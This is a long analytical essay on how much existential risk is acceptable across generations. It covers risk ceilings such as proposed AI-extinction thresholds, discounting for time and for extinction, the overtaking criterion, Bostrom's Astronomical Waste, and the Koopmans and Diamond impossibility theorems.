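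A fixed ceiling on risk makes more sense as a commitment. Each generation gets the benefits of the risks it takes but leaves most of the possible loss to others, so it has a motive to overrate the benefits. A ceiling that it cannot change gives some protection against this, though it sometimes forbids a risk worth taking.

### Fair shares

Nye wants every generation to have an equal chance of survival. Under a fixed budget of risk, each generation's share would then be zero if the future is endless, and tiny if it is long but finite.

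Equality could also refer to a generation's chance of ever existing. Later generations always have a lower chance, however the budget is divided, because more can go wrong before their turn comes. A strict limit on total risk does more to narrow this gap than any rule for dividing the budget. Under a ceiling of 5 points, even the most distant generation has about a 95% chance of existing.

Treating future people equally has some official precedent. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, cites guidelines from Britain's National Radiological Protection Board on the disposal of solid nuclear waste. They require that people living at any time in the future be protected at least as well as people alive now. Under this rule, the risk may fall over time but does not have to.

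Another principle allots the most risk to the generations that gain most from taking it. In a version of the worked example with an end date and no discounting, a generation for whom safety costs four times as much gets twice the risk. This principle could give a larger share to poor and less technologically advanced generations, or to a generation that has to get through one dangerous but valuable transition.

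In *Acceptable Risk*, which covers hazardous technologies in general, the decision scientist Fischhoff (1994) objects to adding up benefits across a society this way, because a total can look good while some people are miserable. The usual defence is that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, but it doesn't require them to do so, and the losers may reasonably want compensation every time. Compensation is harder still between generations. We can leave wealth and knowledge to our descendants, but they cannot compensate us, and after an existential catastrophe nobody is left to compensate.

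Fischhoff proposes a stricter test: a technology's risk is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. He does not discuss future people in setting out this principle, but if we extend it to them, a risky technology with lasting benefits might pass, because our descendants would inherit the gain as well as share the danger of never existing. A risk taken only to increase consumption today would fail, because later people would share the danger and get nothing in return.

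Consent is another reason to limit risk. Fischhoff contrasts a worker who chooses to live beside a plant, for the cheap housing and short commute, with a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. Future people are in the child's position. Fischhoff thinks we cannot ask even all living citizens about every technology, and can at most get general guidance from them on which trade-offs they would accept. Future people cannot give us even this guidance, because they do not exist yet.

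It makes sense for present people to take risks that threaten only themselves and leave a safe world to the unborn. But an existential risk run today also falls on everyone who would have lived later, and none of them has agreed to it. In a future with a known end, earlier generations put more people at risk without their consent, and the last generation risks only its own lives. The lack of consent is therefore a reason to give the earliest generations the smallest share of the risk budget, the reverse of the allocation in the discounted example.

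### Ceilings with numbers

None of these principles produces a number on its own, but people have proposed several fixed limits on the risk of very large disasters. Each would keep the total risk below 1% for about 0.01/r years, where r is the annual limit.

In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Hellman used a criterion from a 1957 report by Sandia, the American weapons laboratory, on the acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear explosion. The criterion was that the expected number of deaths should not exceed the number of Americans who die in natural disasters each year. Hellman applied this to full-scale nuclear war and got a limit of about 0.0005% a year. For nuclear terrorism, which would kill far fewer people, he got 0.5%.

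He granted that the criterion is open to question, but he judged the real risk of nuclear war to be at least a hundred times his limit, and perhaps a thousand. His limit is on the risk of war, not extinction, so the existential risk it allows is smaller. How much smaller depends on how likely civilisation would be to recover.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports a British limit for nuclear reactors of 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and an objective of 1 in a million. These figures apply to each plant separately, so if 400 reactors each just met the objective, the chance of an accident somewhere would be about 1% over 25 years. Society can accept that because it recovers from reactor accidents, but a limit on extinction risk has to cover all sources together.

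Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed a ceiling for the risk of extinction from AI. In pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI, he said that the risk humanity would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year" (quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*). He based the figure on the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers.

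He has given the same number elsewhere with a different justification. He told Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, that the acceptable risk of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, and concluded that the limit for extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* also reports a limit of one in 100 million, but gives the meltdown figure as one in a million. The extinction limit is therefore fairly stable across these accounts, although the meltdown figure it is based on differs by a factor of ten.

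Russell also treats extinction as only ten to a hundred times less acceptable than a meltdown, which is a very small difference given that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations. In the interview, he then says that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. With a limit of one in 100 million, that means an annual risk of 0.1% to 1%. The estimates from company heads in the same article range from 10% to 25%, though one of them is for catastrophic harm rather than extinction. They can't be compared with an annual limit because the article doesn't give the number of years they cover.

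Russell's asteroid argument is older than the debate about AI. Kent, a physicist, discusses it in relation to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and might well kill us all. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than about one in a billion a year. Kent has little sympathy for this test, because an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. We may also be able to do something about asteroids, so we need not simply accept the risk they pose.

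Kent's own limit is much stricter. The radiological guidelines treat an event that would typically kill about five people as unacceptable if its risk is above one in a million a year. Scaled in proportion to deaths, the same standard allows a risk of killing everyone of at most 1 in 10^15 a year, and Kent thinks it should be far lower. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a population of 10 billion, a catastrophe would also prevent about 10^17 future lives, and counting those lowers the limit to 1 in 10^22 a year.

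He concedes that this leaves out the benefits of research, and that critics may find it Utopian. He replies that nobody has shown that such standards are unworkable, and that more theory and more cautious experiments could have considerably lowered the known upper limit on the collider's risk.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds, which are limits on how much risk is acceptable, from capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a system too dangerous. They consider risk thresholds more principled but much harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds as a basis for setting capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions. They do not propose a numerical risk threshold for AI, but for comparison they report other industries' limits for accidents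 that kill 1,000 people, which range from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

Despite their proposal, there still seems to be no accepted numerical ceiling on extinction risk from AI in 2026. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) says that AI has no socially accepted risk tolerance, which lets developers claim safety against standards no one can check. In a later interview, reported in NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell was still urging governments to set acceptable levels for each type of consequence.

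| Ceiling | Highest risk per year | Time until the total reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|
| One British reactor, limit | 1 in 10,000 | 100 years |
| Full-scale nuclear war, Hellman's reading of the 1957 criterion | 1 in 200,000 | 2,000 years |
| One British reactor, objective | 1 in a million | 10,000 years |
| Accident killing 1,000 people, loosest limit in Koessler and colleagues | 1 in a million | 10,000 years |
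| Extinction by AI, Russell | 1 in 100 million | 1 million years |
| Extinction by AI, Russell's stricter figure | 1 in a billion | 10 million years |
| Accident killing 1,000 people, strictest limit in Koessler and colleagues | 1 in 100 billion | 1 billion years |
| Extinction, Kent, counting only people now alive | 1 in 10^15 | 10 trillion years |
| Extinction, Kent, counting future lives | 1 in 10^22 | 10^20 years |

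These horizons are easy to get wrong. According to Kent, Dar and colleagues put the collider's risk of destroying the Earth quickly at less than 1 in 50 million over its ten-year life, and inferred that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. If the risk were at that upper bound, the chance of destroying the Earth would pass 1% after 5 million years and reach 63% after 500 million.

### Whether any of the ceilings falls

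Every limit in the table is constant. Ord asks for a risk that keeps falling, but he gives his numbers as an illustration, not as a proposed ceiling. Hellman's limit could rise, since it depends on how many Americans die in floods and hurricanes. Russell compares living with superintelligent AI to boarding a plane that will never land and has to work perfectly forever. His ceiling is less demanding, since a plane with a constant risk of crashing would eventually crash.

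In existing regulation, the ALARP principle comes closest to a falling ceiling. Koessler and colleagues note that it pushes companies to keep reducing a risk even when the risk is already below the limit. The radiological guidelines that Kent cites, however, require continued efforts only until the risk is below one in a million a year.

The asteroid test could lower the ceiling on acceptable risk over time. It requires an artificial risk to stay below the natural risk from asteroids, so if people learn to deflect asteroids, the artificial risk must drop too. Neither Russell nor the defenders of the test in Kent's account ask for this, but their standard implies it.

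If a constant limit is low enough, lowering it over time also makes little difference. A limit of 1 in 10^15 a year adds up to a total risk of one in a million over the billion years that Kent assumes for the Earth. He applies the limit to each source of danger separately, so the total from many sources would be higher. Meeting the limit also requires evidence that the risk is that low. The most favourable bound on the collider's risk that Kent discusses, based on the Moon's long survival under cosmic rays, was 2 in 100 billion over ten years, which is 2,000 times the limit for that period.

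## Discounting for the chance of extinction and discounting for time itself

In the budget example, early generations got most of the risk only because the planner gave each year's benefit 2% less weight than the previous year's. The example did not justify that 2%. Economists have several different reasons for discounting the future, and some of them don't justify caring less about a distant catastrophe.

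### Four meanings of discounting

Under pure time preference, ρ, someone born in 2126 counts for less than someone born today, even if their lives are equally good and equally certain to happen.

People may also give the future less weight because humanity might go extinct first. If there is a 40% chance that humanity will be gone by year 500, a plan to help the people of year 500 has a 40% chance of helping nobody. The lower weight reflects only that probability and doesn't imply that those people would matter less if they existed.

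Another kind of discounting applies to consumption and not to welfare. If our descendants are richer than we are, an extra dollar does less for them. When γ is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and when γ is 2 it is worth a quarter. The Ramsey rule, which takes its name from the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey, combines this effect with time preference:

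discount rate for consumption = ρ + γg

where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. If climate change or war made later people poorer than us, g would be negative, and a dollar for them could count for more than a dollar today.

The rule gives the value of a little extra consumption, so it should not be used to value extinction, which takes away everything people have. People's lives do not become less valuable because they are rich.

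Finally, some people consider a catastrophe less bad if it comes later. A positive ρ implies this, but a later catastrophe can also be less bad without any discounting. If the world had only 1,000 years left anyway, extinction now would prevent 1,000 years of human life, while extinction in year 900 would prevent 100. Also multiplying the later loss by a discount factor would be a separate ethical judgement.

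### Deriving a discount rate from an uncertain lifetime

Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, studied how people should plan when they do not know how long they will live. Suppose a person's welfare at date t is u_t, and she dies at an unknown date T. Welfare at date t adds to the value of her life only if she is still alive then, which has probability S_t. The expected value of her life is therefore

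∫ S_t e^(−ρt) u_t dt, with the integral running from 0 to infinity.

If the hazard rate is a constant δ, then S_t is e^(−δt), and the two factors in front of u_t combine into e^(−(ρ + δ)t). So a constant hazard rate of δ has the same effect as adding δ to ρ. In a 1979 book on exhaustible resources, the economists Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal applied the same reasoning to humanity, with extinction in place of death.

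Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, give the example of a blackbird waiting for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may strip the bush first. If the crows' arrival has a constant hazard rate, the bird should discount the berries at that rate, even if it doesn't mind waiting.

Bommier (2007) shows in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* that the sum ρ + δ depends on an assumption about risk. If ρ is zero and every year is equally good, the planner in Yaari's model is indifferent between 1,000 certain years and a coin toss between no years and 2,000. Many people would prefer the certain 1,000. Bommier represents this preference by adding up the welfare of a whole life and applying a function φ to the total, so each extra year adds less value than the one before.

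For example, suppose each year adds one unit to the total W, and φ is 1 − e^(−kW). With a constant hazard, the weight on an improvement in year t falls at a rate of δ + k, even though ρ is zero. If k is 0.1% a year, the planner is indifferent between 693 certain years and a coin toss between immediate extinction and an endless future. If the hazard is also 0.1% a year, she discounts at 0.2% a year.

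She gives earlier years more weight because an improvement matters most to her if the future turns out to be short, and then only early ones are sure to arrive in time. If she knew how long the future would be, she would weight all its years equally.

Bommier's paper is about individuals. Bommier and Zuber (2008) take up the same question for society in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?* In the example, at least, social discounting and intergenerational equity can be reconciled, since the planner discounts the future without favouring any generation based on when it lives. The calculations below return to Yaari's assumption.

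### Comparing 2% with 0.1%

Suppose humanity is certain to survive for the next 230 years, and the continuation value V will be the same then as today. If ρ is 2%, the weight on year 230 is e^(−4.6), or about 1%. Certain extinction in that year therefore counts the same as a 1% chance of extinction today. Certain extinction in year 500 counts the same as a 1 in 22,000 chance of extinction today.

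At a discount rate of 2% a year, welfare in year 500 has 0.0045% of the weight of welfare today. At 0.1%, it has 61%, more than 13,000 times as much. If welfare is steady, these percentages are also the shares of the total weight that lie beyond year 500, so at 2% practically nothing that happens after that date can affect a decision.

The two rates also differ in whether evidence about humanity's survival changes them. Suppose people learned that humanity would definitely survive for 500 years. The weight on year 500 would rise from 61% to 100% if the 0.1% was purely a hazard rate, but it would stay at 0.0045% if the 2% was pure time preference.

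### Stern's 0.1% a year

The 0.1% comes from the Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern rejected pure time preference on ethical grounds but allowed for the possibility that future generations would not exist. The figure is a hazard rate, though people often call it Stern's rate of time preference because it appears where ρ usually does in the Ramsey rule.

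The review assumed a risk of nearly 10% a century and acknowledged that this looks high. Natural causes account for only a tiny part of a risk that large, so people can presumably reduce it.

Stern has since defended the practice with the economists Graciela Chichilnisky and Peter Hammond, calling it "extinction discounting". They count only background hazards that people cannot appreciably change, such as supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts and the gradual brightening of the sun. A rate of 0.1% a year seems too high for those hazards alone. If the background rate is below the bound of 1 in 870,000 a year from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, year 500 should have at least 99.94% of the weight of the present.

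A constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year also implies that humanity has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years, roughly as long as people have farmed. This matters little for a climate policy whose main effects come within two centuries. But anyone who used the same constant rate to decide how existential risk should change over time would be assuming from the start that the risk never falls.

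### When the hazard varies

If the hazard varies over time, the weight on date t is still the survival probability S_t, and the discount rate at t is the hazard at t. If the hazards have a finite sum, S_t never falls below S_∞, so even very distant dates keep a substantial weight if S_∞ is high.

| What lowers the weight | Year 100 | Year 500 | Year 10,000 | Year 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ of 2%, no hazard | 14% | 0.0045% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
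| Constant hazard of 0.1%, ρ of zero | 90.5% | 60.7% | 0.0045% | practically 0 |
| Hazard that starts at 0.1% and falls by 1% a year, ρ of zero | 93.9% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| The same falling hazard, ρ of 0.01% | 92.9% | 86.1% | 33.3% | 0.0041% |

In the last row, ρ is tiny and hardly matters for the first few centuries. But unlike the risk, it never falls, so it eventually removes almost all the weight that the fall in risk had preserved. Over the very long run, the effect of a small positive ρ is therefore much closer to that of a large ρ than to that of zero.

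Economists are often wary of discount rates that fall over time, because they can lead people to abandon their own plans. Dasgupta and Maskin discuss people who decide in February to do a seven-hour task on 1 April rather than an eight-hour one on 15 April, and then put it off when April comes. A hazard that falls on known dates does not cause such reversals. The weight of year 200 relative to year 100 depends only on the chance of surviving the century between them, and that chance is the same whether people assess it now or in year 99. (If people don't know the hazard and learn about it from having survived, their discount rate changes for a different reason.)

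### When policy sets the hazard

So far we have assumed that the planner can't change the hazard. But reducing existential risk means changing it, so the discount rate depends on the policy. An analyst who fixes the rate before evaluating the policy can get the answer badly wrong.

Suppose welfare is one unit a year, ρ is zero and the hazard is 0.1%. The expected total is then 1/0.001, or 1,000 units. A safety programme would reduce welfare by 1% every year and permanently halve the hazard. An analyst who kept discounting at 0.1% would value the future with the programme at 990 units and reject it. The correct value is 0.99/0.0005, or 1,980 units, nearly double the value without the programme.

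The programme would be worth having as long as it sacrificed less than half of all welfare. If ρ were 2%, this limit would fall to about 2.4%.

A high extinction hazard raises the discount rate, which weakens the case for long-term projects such as a dam or a forest, because people may not be there to benefit. This reasoning doesn't apply to a programme that reduces the hazard, because the programme changes how likely people are to be there.

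Tsur and Zemel, in *Endogenous Discounting and Climate Policy*, analyse this effect for abrupt climate change. The hazard raises the discount rate but also makes it depend on emissions, and economic growth magnifies the consequences. They find that greenhouse gas emissions should stop at some finite date, so that the risk they create vanishes in the long run. An unregulated market would not produce this result, because each emitter adds to a danger that everyone shares.

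### Should pure time preference be zero?

Ramsey assumed a ρ of zero in his 1928 paper on saving and called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible". The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already argued that the date at which people live cannot affect the value of their happiness. He made an exception for uncertainty, including uncertainty about whether future people will exist, so in modern terms he accepted a positive δ but not a positive ρ.

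The philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen compared distance in time with distance in space. Nobody thinks an injury matters less for each mile between the victim and the person who caused it. Parfit and Cowen granted that predictions get less reliable, that later people may be richer, and that we may owe more to our own children than to strangers. But none of these considerations grows by a fixed percentage every year forever, so they wanted to account for each one directly instead of through a discount rate.

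Special duties to our children are probably the best ethical reason for some kind of time preference. They could justify caring more about our grandchildren than about people 500 years from now. But they hardly explain why strangers 500 years from now should count for more than strangers 600 years from now. And a duty to help one's family first doesn't permit anyone to endanger everybody else.

The Yale economist William Nordhaus criticised Stern mainly for not matching his discount rate to the returns that people actually earn on investments. In Nordhaus's 2007 climate model, ρ was 1.5%, γ was 2 and growth was about 2%, which gives a consumption discount rate of 5.5%. Stern used a ρ of 0.1%, a γ of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives 1.4%. A dollar of consumption a century from now is worth about 25 cents today at Stern's rate and 0.4 cents at Nordhaus's.

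Only 1.4 points of this 4.1-point gap come from ρ and Stern's hazard. The other 2.7 points come from γ and g. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how much an extra dollar would help richer people in the future, which has little to do with extinction.

Nordhaus's argument is strong when wealth can make up for the damage. If ordinary investments earn 5.5% and a sea wall earns 2%, investing the money and leaving our descendants the proceeds may benefit them more than building the wall. But the argument does not apply to an existential catastrophe, because people who never exist cannot benefit from an inheritance.

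Market interest rates are also poor evidence about ρ. They reflect the choices of people planning their own lives, and unborn people do not trade. Someone with a 1% chance of dying each year has reason to discount her own future by about 1% a year even without any pure time preference, but society will go on after her death. Bommier, Lanz and Zuber (2013), in *Models-as-Usual for Unusual Risks?*, add that a model with ordinary discounted utility and a model with aversion to risk in total welfare can both explain the same economy and interest rate.

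We cannot tell from the interest rate which model is right. But Méjean et al., in *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, report that the choice of model greatly affects how far society should cut emissions when there is a risk of a collapse that could mean extinction.

One can still object that if living citizens really are impatient, economists have no right to overrule them. This objection has some force for choices that affect only those citizens, but much less for a risk imposed on people who cannot vote.

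### Arrow on excessive sacrifice

The economist Kenneth Arrow accepted that treating all generations alike was a reasonable demand, but he thought it asked too much of the present. An invented economy shows why. Suppose people live entirely off capital that earns 4% a year. On the best path, the discount rate for consumption equals the return on capital, so ρ + γg = 4%. To make capital grow at a rate of g, people must save a share g/4% of their income, which means that

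share saved = (4% − ρ)/(γ × 4%)

With γ at 1 and Stern's 0.1% as ρ, the formula implies that people should save 97.5% of their income, which almost nobody would accept. Raising ρ to 2% cuts the share to 50%. Keeping ρ at 0.1% and raising γ to 3 cuts it to 32.5%, so anyone who finds 97.5% excessive can also conclude that γ should be higher. This simple formula leaves out wages and technical progress, so it is no guide to what a country should actually save.

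Arrow's intuition is also about how much we may ask of one generation, and a cap on sacrifice would express it more directly than a positive ρ. A positive ρ justifies neglect even when prevention would require little sacrifice. At ρ = 2% a year, preventing certain extinction in year 1,000 is worth no more than removing a 2-in-a-billion risk of extinction today. Arrow later wrote that the case for limiting carbon dioxide was strong enough not to depend on ρ.

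He also used a mathematical argument from the economist Tjalling Koopmans. Suppose the present generation can give up some income to add a small fixed amount to the income of every later generation, for ever. If all generations count equally, the total gain is infinite, and a larger sacrifice is always better until the present generation has almost nothing left. Koopmans showed more generally that a ranking of all endless streams of consumption must give less weight to later dates if it is continuous and always favours making somebody better off without making anybody else worse off.

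Extinction discounting is an answer to this argument. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern imagine an impartial judge who might turn out to be any member of society. If the number of people is finite, she assumes she is equally likely to be any of them. She cannot do this if the generations never end, because equal positive probabilities would add up to infinity. But she can give everyone the same probability conditional on their generation existing. The weight on each member of generation t is then proportional to S_t.

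These weights have a finite total only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. Welfare must also have upper and lower limits. A constant hazard of 0.1% keeps the expected number of people finite if the population is stable, but not if the population grows forever by 0.1% a year or more.

With a stable population, every schedule that gives humanity a positive chance of surviving for ever fails the condition, because the weights never fall below that chance, S_∞. The schedule 1%/t makes extinction certain but still fails, because the chance of survival falls too slowly. The judge can therefore treat all generations equally in this way only if humanity is sure to die out and its chance of surviving falls fast enough. For a future that may never end, the three economists suggest adding a separate term for welfare in the very long run, which one can weight by the chance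 that extinction never comes.

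## Choosing without time preference over an endless future

If humanity may survive forever, a planner with no pure time preference can't rank policies by adding up expected welfare. Whenever S_∞ is positive, the expected length of the future is infinite, so if welfare is constant, its expected total is infinite too. A policy with a 90% chance of long-run survival and one with a 10% chance have the same infinite total. Halving everyone's welfare for a million years would not change that total.

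### The overtaking criterion

The economists Hiroshi Atsumi and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker each proposed a way round this in 1965, and David Gale soon developed a variant. The idea is to add up each policy's expected welfare only as far as some date T, and then to let T grow. If a_t and b_t are the expected welfare in period t under policies A and B, then A overtakes B if there is a date after which

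(a_1 − b_1) + (a_2 − b_2) + … + (a_T − b_T) > 0 for every T

The criterion gives every period full weight and doesn't require either total to be finite. It can therefore rank the risk schedules 1%/t and 1%/t², even though both have an infinite expected duration. The second has the higher running total from period 2 onwards, and the gap grows without limit.

If welfare stays constant for as long as humanity survives, any gain in S_∞, the probability that humanity survives forever, outranks any finite gain in consumption. Suppose policy A raises S_∞ by ε but causes a one-off loss equal to C periods of welfare. Once the survival probabilities are close to their long-run values, A adds about ε periods of expected welfare in every period, so it makes up the loss after roughly C/ε periods, however large C is. If ε is one in a million and C is 1,000, that takes a billion periods.

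Permanent gains in welfare are different because they also last forever. The choice then depends on S_∞ multiplied by the level at which welfare settles. A permanent 10% rise in welfare exactly offsets a fall in S_∞ from 99% to 90%.

Ranking schedules first by S_∞ can mean waiting a very long time for the preferred schedule to overtake another. Of the earlier schedules, the one whose risk falls by a tenth each period overtakes the one with 1% spikes in periods 1, 10, 100 and so on only after about 11 billion periods.

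It can also recommend wild gambles. Suppose humanity can either have a million good periods for certain and then die out, or take a gamble that gives it a one-in-a-million chance of lasting for ever and otherwise ends in immediate extinction. The gamble's expected total overtakes that of the certain option after a trillion periods. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "infinity-obsessed" if it ranks any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, above every certain finite one.

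Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, objects that the criterion leaves many paths unranked, because the paths' running totals may keep crossing. If A yields 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 … and B yields 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 …, A is one unit ahead after every odd period and one behind after every even period. With constant welfare, this problem can only affect policies with the same chance of long-run survival, S_∞, because if the chances differ, one policy's lead must eventually grow without limit.

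### *Astronomical Waste*

A very long but finite future gives a less extreme version of the same priority. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) first estimates the loss from delay, supposing that ten billion people could live around each of the 10^13 stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy. Each second's delay in settling the supercluster would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

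This argument favors reducing existential risk over developing technology as fast as possible, because galaxies last for billions of years and we could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

The figure follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the settled future would last L years at a constant value per year. A delay of d years loses a share d/L of that value. If the delay raises the chance of reaching the settled future from S to S + 0.01, the gain and loss balance when

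d = 0.01 × L/(S + 0.01)

If L is a billion years and the chance rises from 99% to 100%, d is 10 million years. If it rises from 49% to 50%, d is 20 million years.

The argument assumes that future lives are worth living, that value keeps adding up as the population grows, and that later lives count as much as earlier ones. Bostrom says that even with some discounting, delay would still lose an enormous amount of value. But how long a delay a gain in safety is worth is very sensitive to the discount rate ρ. At a ρ of 0.1% a year, raising safety from 99% to 100% is worth a delay of only about ten years.

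A constant hazard of 0.1% a year after settlement would have the same effect, because the settled future would then last only 1,000 years on average. In an endless future, the exchange rate would stay near ten million years only if ρ and the remaining hazard added up to no more than about one in a billion a year. So the argument works only if the planner doesn't discount and existential risk has almost disappeared.

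It also requires caring about people who might never exist. On a "person-affecting" view, we owe consideration mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. Each living person would then lose perhaps 40 years of life to extinction, a harm Bostrom thinks is in the same range as poverty and disease. If people now alive might live long enough to enjoy the settled future, preventing extinction would matter far more, but so would reaching that future quickly, because they could die of old age first.

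Bostrom sets aside the possibility of affecting infinitely many people. In an endless future with constant welfare and no discounting, any gain in S_∞ is worth any finite delay, so there is no exchange rate between the two.

### A step that is always worth delaying

That priority can leave a planner without a best choice. Suppose welfare is 1 per period, and a new technology would raise it permanently to 1.1. Introducing it carries a one-off risk of existential catastrophe, and there are no other risks. Safety research makes steady progress, so the risk is r/(n + 1) if people wait n periods first, where r is 20%.

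Waiting one more period costs at most 0.1 units of welfare. In return, it lowers the risk from r/(n + 1) to r/(n + 2), which raises expected welfare in every later period by

1.1 × r/((n + 1)(n + 2))

This gain is small but permanent, so it always repays the cost in the end.

| Periods of delay | Risk of the step | Expected welfare per period afterwards | Periods until one further delay pays off |
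|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.88 | none |
| 1 | 10% | 0.99 | none |
| 2 | 6.7% | 1.027 | 2 |
| 9 | 2% | 1.078 | about 40 |
| 99 | 0.2% | 1.0978 | about 4,500 |
| 999 | 0.02% | 1.0998 | about 454,000 |
| Never acts | none | 1 | – |

By the overtaking criterion, acting after 1,000 periods is better than acting after 999, and acting after 1,001 is better still. But a society that always waits never gets the technology, so its welfare stays at 1, which is worse than acting after any delay of two or more periods.

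The philosopher John Pollock described a similar problem, in which an immortal owns a bottle of EverBetter wine that improves every day. Whatever day she chooses to open it, waiting one more day would be better, but if she always waits, she never drinks it.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses several such puzzles. In one, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. The next evening, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell, and so on. The man always accepts, so he never leaves Hell.

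They argue that when every option has a better one, there is no single answer to what one should do. If the achievable value has an upper limit, they suggest picking a large number. The limit here is 1.1, and waiting 99 periods gets within 0.2% of it. Stopping there seems sensible, although the overtaking criterion gives no reason to do so.

The outcome also depends on whether people can commit themselves. Someone who can irrevocably fix a late date will do well, but according to Arntzenius and colleagues, someone who can't may end up with a disastrous result without having made any irrational choice. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, disputes their defence of standard decision theory. He argues that they can't excuse a decision rule just because it leads to disaster only for people who can't commit themselves.

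Separate generations are in an especially weak position because none can bind the next. In the delay example, a generation that expects a later one to act does better by waiting. But once the risk is low enough, a generation that expects nobody else to act should act itself. No fixed schedule for action is therefore stable, because the generation after the last scheduled date would have reason to act too, and if there is no last date, every scheduled generation has reason to leave the action to a later one.

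A best date does exist if waiting carries its own risk, which the technology would end. Suppose each period without the technology carries a 0.001% risk of existential catastrophe. Waiting is then worthwhile only while the step's risk falls by more than 0.001 percentage points per period, so the best date comes after about 140 periods. Many other problems also have a best plan. *On Existence of Overtaking Optimal Trajectories Over an Infinite Time Horizon* proves this for undiscounted problems under general convexity assumptions, which roughly require that people can always choose a mixture of two possible plans. A step that people can only take completely or not at all does not fit those assumptions.

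### The Koopmans and Diamond theorems

The overtaking criterion leaves some policies unranked and can't always identify a best one. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers 2014) surveys the theorems that limit how far another rule can improve on it while still treating all generations equally. These theorems concern streams, which are endless lists of welfare or consumption by period. For risky policies, the entries can be expected welfare.

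Koopmans asked what a complete ranking of all bounded consumption streams must look like if it satisfies five conditions:

- Continuity: if one stream is strictly better than another, sufficiently small changes in every period don't reverse the order.
- Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone can sometimes make a stream better or worse.
- Independence: the comparison of options for the first period, the first two periods, or all periods after the first doesn't depend on what happens in the remaining periods.
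- Stationarity: if two streams begin with the same first period, removing it and moving everything else forward doesn't change their order.
- Monotonicity: a stream with at least as much in every period is at least as good.

He proved that any such ranking must be equivalent to maximising

u(x_1) + αu(x_2) + α²u(x_3) + …

where x_t is consumption in period t, u is its utility, and α is between 0 and 1. Since α is below 1, there must be some positive pure time preference, though none of the five conditions mentions impatience. The theorem does not say how large ρ should be. It could be 2% a year or one in a billion.

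Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, started instead from equal treatment, requiring that swapping the welfare of any two generations leave a stream equally good. He also required that a stream be strictly better if some generation gains and none loses (strong Pareto). A theorem he credited to Yaari shows that no complete ranking of streams with welfare between 0 and 1 can satisfy both conditions and also be continuous.

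To see where the conflict comes from, suppose stream x begins with 0 and stream y with 1, and both then list all the fractions between 0 and 1 in the same order. By strong Pareto, y is strictly better than x.

Now we choose a large number n and find the generations in x that have 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n in the shared list. We raise the welfare of each by 1/n. The altered stream contains the same values as y, with finitely many of them in different places, so equal treatment makes it exactly as good as y. No generation's welfare has changed by more than 1/n, so we can bring the altered stream as close to x as we like by making n large enough. Continuity then implies that x is at least as good as y, which contradicts strong Pareto.

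The overtaking criterion satisfies equal treatment and strong Pareto, but not continuity. A constant gain in every period forever, however small, outranks any one-off loss, but if the gain is exactly zero, the loss decides the ranking. This jump gives S_∞ its absolute priority.

Without continuity, complete rankings with equal treatment and strong Pareto do exist, as Lauwers explains. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved this in 1980, but his proof depends on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assert that something exists without saying how to find it. Later theorems by Lauwers and William Zame showed that this was unavoidable, because nobody can write down an explicit rule that satisfies equal treatment and strong Pareto and also ranks every pair of streams.

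This is less damaging for existential risk than it sounds, because a planner doesn't need to rank every conceivable stream. The overtaking criterion already ranks policies with the same constant welfare and different values of S_∞. The delay example is more troubling because there is no best option, even though all the relevant options have a clear ranking.

### Four ways out

The main alternatives each give an answer in the delay example, but the answers are far apart.

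| Method | Best number of periods to wait |
|---|---|
| The future ends after 10,000 periods | 147 |
| The future ends after 1 million periods | 1,482 |
| The future ends after 1 billion periods | about 46,900 |
| Value of a whole history has an upper limit | never act |
| ρ of 2% per period | 11 |
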